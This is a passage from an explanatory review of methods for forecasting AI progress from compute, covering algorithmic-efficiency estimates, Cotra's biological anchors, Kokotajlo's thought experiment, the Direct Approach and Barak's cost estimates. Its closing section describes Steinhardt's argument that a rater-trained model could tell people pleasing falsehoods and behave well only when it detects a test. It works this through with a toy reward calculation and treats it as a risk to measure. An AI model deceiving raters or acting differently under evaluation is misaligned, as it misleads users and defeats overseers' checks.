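The highest figures are in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of capability, it identifies the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, and measures how fast the compute required fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across levels is a 16-fold reduction per year, and an average with subjective weights is 60-fold. It forecasts a reduction of about 20-fold over the following year, with an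 80% interval from 2 to 200.

These figures describe catch-up, meaning how fast it becomes easier to reach a level that another developer has already reached. Developers who are catching up can train on the outputs of stronger models, which the developer of the strongest model cannot do. Ho and colleagues excluded models trained this way. The figures also include gains from post-training, which the estimate of 3 does not. So 16 and 60 are poor estimates of how much larger a model trained with older methods would have to be to match today's best, although people may well use them that way.

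None of the estimates is firm. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the progress may come from better data rather than better algorithms.

### What a tenfold increase buys

An equivalent size doesn't measure what a model can do. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt tried to translate it into capabilities for systems that already match top human professionals. He was interested in the first year after AI systems take over all the research at an AI company. His median guess is that better software would raise effective compute by a factor of a million during that year.

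He estimates that each tenfold increase allows three times as many copies of the system, each running 1.25 times as fast, and makes each copy more able. He describes the gain in ability as a 20-fold improvement in rank within a profession, where moving from 1,000th best to 100th best would be a tenfold improvement. Beyond the human range, he prefers to describe the same gain as about 1.2 standard deviations of ability among people in the profession.

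Over six tenfold increases, 20,000 copies working at 50 times human speed would become about 20 million working at 200 times human speed. Each copy would improve by 7.2 standard deviations, ending up about six standard deviations above the best people. That lead would be larger than the gap between the best person and the median in a profession of two million, which is about five standard deviations.

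The main evidence is a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams with known human results. GPT-4 did better by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, 1.0 and 1.4 on two parts of the GRE, 1.2 on the LSAT and 1.9 on AP calculus, an average of 1.2. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5. That supports something like one standard deviation per tenfold increase in effective compute, but the gains vary by a factor of almost four across exams. Multiplied by six, the SAT gain would be 3 standard deviations and the calculus gain more than 11. Greenblatt's rough reading of AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program, gives 2 to 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase.

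Greenblatt calls the essay more speculative than his usual work and says that the figure of 1.2 has "huge error bars". He notes that AI systems will probably have very different strengths from people, and might be far superhuman at some parts of a job by the time they match experts overall. In some fields extra ability may soon stop helping much. Nobody can check this in people, because no person is six standard deviations better than the best. He also extrapolates the exam comparison from at most a 30-fold increase to a million-fold one.

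### Gains that grow with scale

All these conversions assume that a better method is worth the same factor at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had found that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for this gain by training small models with and without the main inventions of the period. Together, the changes they tested made training 7.9 times more efficient, less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate effects. Even with generous allowances for untested inventions, the total gain stayed below a factor of 100.

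Most of the missing efficiency seems to come from replacing LSTMs, an older type of network, with Transformers. The benefit of this change grows with compute. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

Such a growing gap appears whenever two recipes have different scaling exponents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the avoidable loss falls as C^−0.08 under the old recipe and as C^−0.10 under the new one. To match a model trained with compute C under the new recipe, the old recipe needs compute proportional to C^(0.10/0.08), or C^1.25. The gain therefore grows as C^0.25. If the gain is 10-fold at 10^18 FLOP, it is 100-fold at 10^22 and 1,000-fold at 10^26. A developer who measured the gain on small models at 10^18 FLOP and applied it to the largest at 10^26 would underestimate their equivalent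 size by a factor of 100. If the new recipe had the smaller exponent, its advantage would shrink with scale and eventually disappear.

Gundlach and colleagues extend their curves to about 10^22 FLOP, the compute typical of notable models in 2023, and estimate that the Transformer contributes a factor of 352. The better split between parameters and text that Hoffmann and colleagues found contributes a factor of 3.7, and everything else 2.6. Together these multiply to about 3,400, which is reasonably close to 22,000 on a logarithmic scale. But their largest model had 29 million parameters, and training it on 20 tokens per parameter would take only about 10^17 FLOP. They are therefore extrapolating by a factor of about 100,000, and the result depends on a difference between two exponents that is hard to measure. They acknowledge this sensitivity and say that better settings for the LSTMs might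 narrow the gap.

If they are right, a yearly rate of progress depends on the recipe used as the baseline. For a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers, the efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while the advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of 2. Much of what looks like yearly progress would then come from spending more compute on the Transformer, which was invented in 2017, and progress would slow down if compute stopped growing. The rise in MATH scores that Zhang and colleagues saw mainly at high compute fits this account, though it has other possible explanations.

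### When no size is enough

The old recipe may also be unable to match the new model at any size. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress*, on image recognition, notes that early models "might need arbitrary amounts of compute" to perform as well as recent ones. How much better methods appear to matter therefore depends on the performance target. They seem to matter little if old models can reach the target with a little more compute, but appear to explain nearly all of the improvement if the target is hard.

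Kim and colleagues' 300-million-parameter model reached a lower loss than they had estimated for an infinitely large model trained directly on the same text, so it has no equivalent size under that simpler recipe. The formulas for N_eff and D_eff cannot show this, because they always multiply the old size by a finite number. For some abilities, equivalent size makes no sense, since a model that accepts only text cannot describe a photograph however many parameters it has.

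### One number for many abilities

A new model and its hypothetical equivalent may also be equal only on average. The table below gives estimates of how much compute a Llama 2 model would need to match Phi-2, based on scores that Ruan and colleagues collected. The estimates rest on the crude assumption that accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, and the last column is a reconstruction.

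| Test | Llama 2, 7 billion | Llama 2, 70 billion | Phi-2 | Llama 2 compute to match, as a multiple of Phi-2's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 77.7% | 87.3% | 74.9% | 2 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 43.8% | 69.8% | 57.9% | 13 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.8% | 29.9% | 49.4% | 500 |

On a multilingual test of common sense, Phi-2 barely beats guessing, while even the smallest Llama 2 model scores 75%. Describing Phi-2 as equivalent to a Llama 2 model several times its size would hide this difference. Ruan and colleagues treat Phi as an outlier, probably because its developers used other models to write much of its training text, and the compute used to write it isn't included in Phi's total. But smaller differences are common. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse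 on a benchmark that involves images.

Training on test-like questions can instead make model families look more alike than they are. Principal component analysis picks up anything that makes scores rise together. If many developers train on exam-style questions, their models will improve together on exam-style benchmarks, and those benchmarks will predict one another well but may predict an unfamiliar task much less well. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work by Dominguez-Olmedo and others, who found that training on the test task makes performance look more predictable and distorts comparisons over time. Such training would also inflate estimates of effective compute, because newer models' scores would seem to come from better general methods.

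Zhang and colleagues looked for one form of this by comparing scores on the 2025 AIME competition with scores on an older set of MATH problems. If the AIME questions had leaked into training data, models released after the competition should have done better on it than their MATH scores predicted. Among 90 models, the newer ones did slightly better than predicted, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.15). The comparison couldn't detect heavier training on competition problems in general, because that would raise both scores.

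## Brain comparisons and thought experiments about enormous models

Every method so far starts from the scores or losses of trained models. Some forecasters instead want to know how much compute training transformative AI would take, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. No benchmark measures change on that scale, and the likely answers are far beyond the range of compute used to fit any existing curve. Forecasters have therefore used sizes from biology, imagined what developers would build with vastly more compute, and calculated how closely a model would have to imitate human writing.

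### From the brain to a training run

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asks how much compute a transformative model would need if researchers had only the methods of 2020. She wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Its main formula is

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, which is the time it takes to do what a person does in one second. H is the horizon length, roughly how many subjective seconds one has to watch two similar models to see which does better. P is the number of parameters. Training requires K × P^α data points, each a stretch of experience H subjective seconds long.

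Cotra's central estimate for the human brain is 10^15 operations per second. She multiplies this by ten because she expects networks designed by people to be somewhat less efficient, so F is 10^16. To convert operations to parameters, she uses the fact that existing networks perform between 1 and 100 operations per parameter each time they run. She guesses that a model working at human speed would run between 0.1 and 10 times a second. These ranges imply 10^13 to 10^17 parameters, and she centres her estimate on 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain.

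The calculation below uses one set of assumptions from the report. It takes K = 1,700 and α = 0.8 from one of Cotra's examples and sets H to 8.8 hours, the middle of her medium range.

Data points: 1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10^14

Operations per data point: 10^16 × 32,000 seconds ≈ 3.2 × 10^20

Training compute: about 2 × 10^35 FLOP

Cotra combined whole probability distributions instead of central values, and her median for this case is lower, at about 3 × 10^34 FLOP. That is still 60 million times the compute used for Grok 4.

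### Why the horizon matters so much

A language model gets feedback on every token it predicts, so its horizon can be as short as a second. Cotra doubts that such a short horizon is enough to train a transformative model. She thinks the model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, and ordinary training is far less efficient. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, trained on 400,000 subjective years of play, while professional players train for a few years.

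Cotra expects researchers to need meta-learning, which means training a model to be good at learning. Natural selection improved animals' ability to learn over generations that each lasted months or years. By default, Cotra assumes it would take a similar amount of time to see which of two models learns better.

H multiplies everything else, so a one-year horizon requires a million times as much compute as a 32-second horizon. Cotra calls the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty, and she lists several ways to shorten it. Human raters can reward promising early steps, developers can break long reasoning into short pieces, and skills learned on short problems may carry over to long ones.

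In one toy model, she divides the training data among tasks that last from one second to about 32 years. If 80% of the data goes to the shortest tasks, 80% of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on, the average horizon is 15 minutes. If the share is 20% at each step, the average is 4.4 years, and nobody knows which share is realistic.

### Six biological anchors

Cotra repeats the exercise from other starting points and gives each a weight according to how plausible she finds it.

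| Anchor | Starting point | Median compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | the brain's operations from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | feedback after about 32 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | feedback after about 9 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
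| Brain-sized network, long horizon | feedback after about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | operations in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low.

Some of these figures rest on very rough calculations. For evolution, Cotra assumes that 10^21 creatures are alive at any time, each with a brain like a nematode worm's that performs 10^4 operations a second. Over 10^16 seconds, that makes 10^41 operations. For the lifetime anchor, 10^15 operations a second over a billion seconds gives 10^24. She raises this second estimate about a thousandfold, partly because existing models need far more experience than people do, and then raises it again because 10^27 FLOP was already nearly affordable and nobody had built a transformative model.

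Cotra tests the genome anchor on a smaller problem, training a model to learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. With the formula above, training would take about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and cost $200 million in 2020. If the model needed only as many parameters as a mouse's genome has bytes, training would cost a few million dollars. Nobody had built such a model, which she counts as evidence against the genome anchor. Several developers have since trained models with more than 2 × 10^25 FLOP, but for other purposes, so those models do not test her estimate directly.

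In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander (2026) observes that the high and low anchors cancel out. A forecaster who kept only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would get almost the same date as one who used all the anchors.

### From compute to a date

Cotra then projected how fast computing would get cheaper, how much more developers would spend and how fast methods would improve. The result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors* (2022), Alexander's earlier review of the report.

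In his 2026 review, Alexander compares these projections with what happened. Cotra's forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close, but she underestimated algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch AI estimates 200%, or a tripling. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a program from 2012, halved every 16 months. That is a gain of about 68% a year. Cotra used a lower rate because she thought researchers would progress more slowly on a transformative task than on a simple benchmark. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

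Including smaller errors in the same direction, the projections implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew about 10.7-fold. A trillionfold increase takes 22 years at the projected rate and 12 at the actual rate. Alexander reports that when John Crox put the newer figures into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, the forecast moved from 2043 to 2030. In 2022, Cotra had already moved her own median to 2040.

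So events have tested the growth rates, one of which was badly wrong, but not yet the date. Alexander says a median in the 2050s no longer seems plausible, but he is comparing it with other people's forecasts, which now mostly range from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

The compute requirement has been partly tested. Grok 4 came out five years after Cotra's report. Its training compute was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods if methods improved threefold each year, or 4 × 10^30 if they improved sixfold. No model has transformed the economy, which is evidence against the lifetime anchor's estimate of 10^28 FLOP but has little bearing on the other anchors. Even the evidence against the lifetime anchor is limited, because economic effects take time and developers have tried only some of the ways to use that much compute.

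Alexander also thinks that events have ruled out the shortest horizons, because AI systems can already do tasks that take people hours and are still not generally intelligent. But this confuses the length of task a model can complete with the length of experience it needs for each piece of feedback in training. If a model trained mainly to predict the next token can do an hour's work, short-horizon training has carried over to longer tasks, as Cotra hoped it might. Developers now also train models on longer tasks, so the evidence is mixed.

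### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the forum LessWrong, argued against the whole approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. Alexander paraphrases him as saying that people have kept making such forecasts, that none has worked, and that two years before the end of the world somebody will publish another one showing that human-level AI is 30 years away.

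Yudkowsky did not trust the anchors, and he expected somebody to find a new approach that would make the calculation irrelevant. Cotra's model assumes that better methods steadily reduce the compute needed. But some inventions are hard to describe as yearly gains in efficiency. Nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900, for example, and by 1920 people could.

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of the method but still defended it. He read Cotra's report as setting a limit on how late transformative AI is likely to arrive. If 2020 methods would probably work with some amount of compute, transformative AI should arrive by the time developers can afford that amount, and a new approach could only bring the date forward. Cotra's weights fit this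 reading fairly well, since she gives an 80% chance that the compute in the long-horizon estimate, or less, would be enough.

A loose upper limit is much less useful than a date, though. It doesn't help anyone choose between preparing for 2030 and preparing for 2050, and readers were using the report for practical decisions. Epoch AI noted that, anecdotally, people working on AI governance had already drawn on the report's results. The limit also fails if 2020 methods would never work at any size. Cotra allows for this possibility, but we can't estimate its probability from biological calculations.

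In the 2026 review, Alexander writes that as of February he had seen no new approach of the kind Yudkowsky expected, and that progress had stayed fairly smooth and measurable. But he thinks Yudkowsky's argument that either deep learning would succeed early or somebody would replace it was a good reason to expect AI before 2050. He also credits another critic, the blogger Nostalgebraist, with seeing that such an elaborate model could depend on one or two inputs. Nostalgebraist mainly had in mind the falling price of hardware but also mentioned algorithms.

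### A trillion times more compute

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), the philosopher Daniel Kokotajlo asks what people could build with a given amount of compute, whereas Cotra asks how much compute a given technology needs. ("OOM" stands for order of magnitude, a factor of ten.) Kokotajlo imagines that in 2016 a fairy makes every computer a trillion times faster, with memory and bandwidth to match. Researchers keep the ideas they had up to 2020. A project that used 10^23 FLOP in reality can use 10^35. He sketches five projects, and two of them show how the argument works.

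OmegaStar is Kokotajlo's hypothetical, larger version of AlphaStar. AlphaStar had about a tenth as many parameters as a honeybee has synapses, and OmegaStar is ten million times larger, about the size of a human brain. Kokotajlo estimates that training it to match AlphaStar at StarCraft would take at most 10^30 FLOP. Developers would then train it just as thoroughly on all 30,000 games in an online store, and on predicting text, images and video. Kokotajlo estimates that the games would take 10^34 FLOP, a tenth of the budget. His figures allow up to 3 × 10^34 FLOP, which is still within the budget.

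Amp(GPT-7) starts with a language model that has 10^17 parameters and trains on 10^17 data points. The usual formula gives

6 × 10^17 × 10^17 = 6 × 10^34 FLOP

which is more than half the budget, although Kokotajlo rounds it to 10^34. Users then build a library of functions out of calls to the model, such as one that breaks a question into parts and another that checks a fact. Developers combine these into 50,000 large "bureaucracies", run each for 100 million calls, keep the best, and repeat for 50,000 generations. That makes 2.5 × 10^17 calls. If each call produces one token, at two operations per parameter, the search costs 5 × 10^34 FLOP and the whole project slightly exceeds 10^35. But a call that checks a fact would normally produce hundreds of tokens, so developers could afford only a much smaller search.

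The scaling laws may also not hold for a training run this large. Kokotajlo expects the model's loss to be about a quarter of GPT-3's. The 2020 compute law gives 27%, but only because it has no minimum loss, and 10^34 FLOP is far past the point where Kaplan and colleagues expected it to fail. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published, which include a minimum, total loss falls by only 15%, from 2.00 to 1.70, while the avoidable part shrinks to a fortieth of GPT-3's. Neither figure shows what the model could do. The fairy also supplies no text, and training would need 10^17 tokens, five times the top of Epoch AI's range for what will be available by 2030.

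The other three projects simulate evolution, design machines by trial and error in detailed simulations, and search for a working model of a brain.

Kokotajlo gives a 90% chance that, with a trillion times more hardware, at least one project would have produced transformative AI by the end of 2020. His reasoning alone would put it at 99%, but he lowers it out of caution. In Cotra's model, this number is the probability that 2020 methods need no more than 10^35 FLOP. He reads her distribution as giving about 50%. He estimates that someone who says 80% should expect transformative AI around 2040 instead of 2050. The argument doesn't require anyone to actually get that much hardware, since better methods reduce the requirement every year.

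### Inputs without outcomes

In a comment published with Kokotajlo's essay, a reviewer praised the question but found the sketches unconvincing. The reviewer argued that they describe what goes into each project and leave readers to assume that the result will be impressive. For example, the reviewer said people could already run a smaller version of the Amp search with GPT-3, using perhaps 1,600 generations instead of 50,000, but nobody had explained what 1,600 would be too few to achieve or why 50,000 would be enough.

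Kokotajlo mostly accepted this. He said he could have argued from scaling laws, or from AlphaStar's skill at StarCraft, but had run out of space and time and was wary of publishing designs for powerful AI. He had mainly wanted to identify the disagreement that most affected predicted dates. He also said he would welcome an essay explaining why none of the five designs would work.

The reviewer's point is serious because the probability comes entirely from the reader's reaction to the sketches. Having five sketches also adds less than it seems to. If each project had a 37% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 90% if their outcomes were independent, but it could be as low as 37% if they all depended on the same missing ingredient, such as a good training signal for long tasks. Most of the projects combine a very large model with a very large search, although Kokotajlo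 calls them distinct.

Smaller versions of the designs can be tested, although no experiment can settle the question at 10^35 FLOP. Plotting one design's results against compute would provide better evidence than any of the sketches.

### How long a judge needs to spot the model

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) try to replace these intuitions with a calculation. Epoch AI calls their method the Direct Approach. They assume that if an expert cannot distinguish a model's work from a person's, the model is at least as competent as the person. A model can also be competent without imitating people, as when a program plays Go brilliantly in an obviously inhuman style. The compute needed for perfect imitation is therefore an upper bound on the compute needed for competence.

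Their method uses the loss law of Hoffmann and colleagues. The loss above the floor, L − E, is also the average amount of evidence that each token gives an ideal judge about whether a model or a person wrote it. Human judges miss most of this evidence, so they need more tokens by some factor s, the slowdown. For a judge who starts with no opinion and stops at 90% confidence, their result simplifies to

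k ≈ 1.76 × s / (L − E)

where k is the number of tokens the judge has to read. Chinchilla's avoidable loss is about 0.25, so an ideal judge would need 7 tokens, and a judge with a slowdown of 50 would need about 360.

A forecaster chooses a length k, works out the loss it requires and uses the scaling law to find the compute. Barnett and Besiroglu asked their colleagues at Epoch AI for estimates. The colleagues put the slowdown s mostly between 10 and 289, and the k needed for transformative AI mostly between 3,100 and 142,000 tokens, roughly from a long article to a book. The rest of this calculation is a reconstruction that uses the middle of each range, a slowdown of 53 and a length of 21,000 tokens.

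Avoidable loss allowed: 1.76 × 53 / 21,000 ≈ 0.0045

Parameters and tokens with the least compute: 4 × 10^15 and 5 × 10^18

Training compute: about 10^35 FLOP

The close agreement with Cotra's median is fragile because compute grows as the 6.5th power of k/s, so a tenfold increase in k raises the answer about three million times. The ranges for k and s alone imply something like 10^28 to 10^42 FLOP. The scaling law adds more uncertainty. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated in 2024, the same inputs give about 3 × 10^32 FLOP, 400 times less than the central result.

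The estimate depends heavily on the slowdown, s, which varies with the judge. A less attentive judge has a higher s, which lowers the estimate. An ideal judge, with s = 1, would raise it from 10^35 to about 10^46. A model could therefore pass as human to an ordinary reader who misses errors that would stop a program from running. Barnett and Besiroglu address this by allowing the judge unlimited time and tools, but a slowdown of 53 may then be too high.

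They present the estimate as speculative and untested. Its main advantage over biological anchors is that experiments can improve it. To measure s, they propose showing volunteers a text one word at a time, paying them to decide quickly and accurately whether a model wrote it, and comparing their performance with an ideal judge's. They also suggest checking the method on tic-tac-toe, chess and Go, for which researchers already know how much compute was enough. Such tests could show whether the method gives a valid upper bound for narrow tasks, but choosing the right k for transforming an economy would still require judgement.

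### Barak's estimates of cost and reliability

Even if an enormous model can be trained, it may cost too much to use. In *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate*, Boaz Barak (2022) assumes for the sake of argument that scale is enough, and asks what it would cost to replace an above-average remote worker with a model. He estimates from benchmark trends and a rough comparison with the brain that the model would need at least 10 to 100 trillion parameters.

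Barak estimates training costs by starting from about $5 million for GPT-3 and scaling with the square of model size, since training text should grow in proportion to the model. For running costs, he assumes that an hour of a worker's speech and unspoken reasoning takes 100,000 to a million tokens, including several attempts at each answer so that the system can pick the best. The last row below applies his formulas to Cotra's central estimate.

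| Parameters | Training cost | Cost per hour of work |
|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | $50 billion | $100 to $1,000 |
| 100 trillion | $5 trillion | $1,000 to $10,000 |
| 300 trillion | $45 trillion | $3,000 to $30,000 |

He doubts that anyone would build a system that cost over $100 billion to train, or use one widely at $1,000 an hour. These are 2022 prices for dense models, so cheaper chips and sparse models would lower them.

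Reliability is a separate problem, because errors build up over a long task. Even at 95% accuracy per step, a model completes 20 steps without an error only 36% of the time. Barak expects the last few percentage points of accuracy to be the hardest to gain, with each reduction in errors requiring a more than proportional increase in scale. He concludes that generally useful AI is probably achievable but will need more than scale.

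A reader replied in the comments that a model's size and the compute used to run it can substitute for each other. AlphaCode, a DeepMind program, writes a huge number of candidate solutions to a programming problem and filters them, so a smaller model can match a larger one. Barak agreed that this could work in restricted areas like coding, but thought that open-ended tasks would still need a large model.

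Events have at least partly supported the reader's view. Alexander describes a sudden acceleration around 2024 in the length of tasks that AI systems could complete, when developers began to let models use much more compute while answering. A forecast based only on parameters or training compute omits this source of improvement. The acceleration also supports Barak's point that the cost of running a model matters as much as the cost of training it.

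### Predicting behaviour as well as ability

None of these estimates predicts how a very large model would behave. Jacob Steinhardt, who commissioned the MATH forecasts, argued in essays in 2022 and 2023 that thought experiments can help. Trends in existing models leave out behaviour that has not emerged yet, and comparisons with people depend on models resembling people. In a thought experiment, the forecaster starts from what training rewards and considers what a much more capable model would do to get that reward.

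Deception is his best-known example. If developers train a model on ratings from people, a weak model gets good ratings only by being helpful. A model that can predict what its raters believe could also get good ratings by telling them what they want to hear, including falsehoods. If it could recognise when it was being tested, it might behave well only during tests.

A simple example with invented numbers shows how this could emerge with scale. Suppose an honest but unwelcome answer earns 0.4 points, while a pleasing falsehood earns 1 point if the rater misses it and nothing if the rater catches it. Falsehoods score higher on average once raters catch fewer than 60% of them. If larger models write more convincing falsehoods, the catch rate might fall from 90% to 70%, and honest answers would still score higher. If it fell further to 50%, falsehoods would score higher, even though the developers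 had not changed the reward.

An incentive to deceive does not guarantee that a model will do so. Training might never find a deceptive strategy, or might establish honest behaviour before deception becomes advantageous. The argument also includes no estimate of the model size at which the behaviour would change. Steinhardt treats thought experiments as one source of evidence among several. They are most useful when they identify something researchers can measure in smaller models, such as how often raters miss a false answer or how well a model can distinguish a test from ordinary use. One clear case would be enough to show that the predicted behaviour is possible, but a larger model could still be unsafe even if no model tested so far had shown it.
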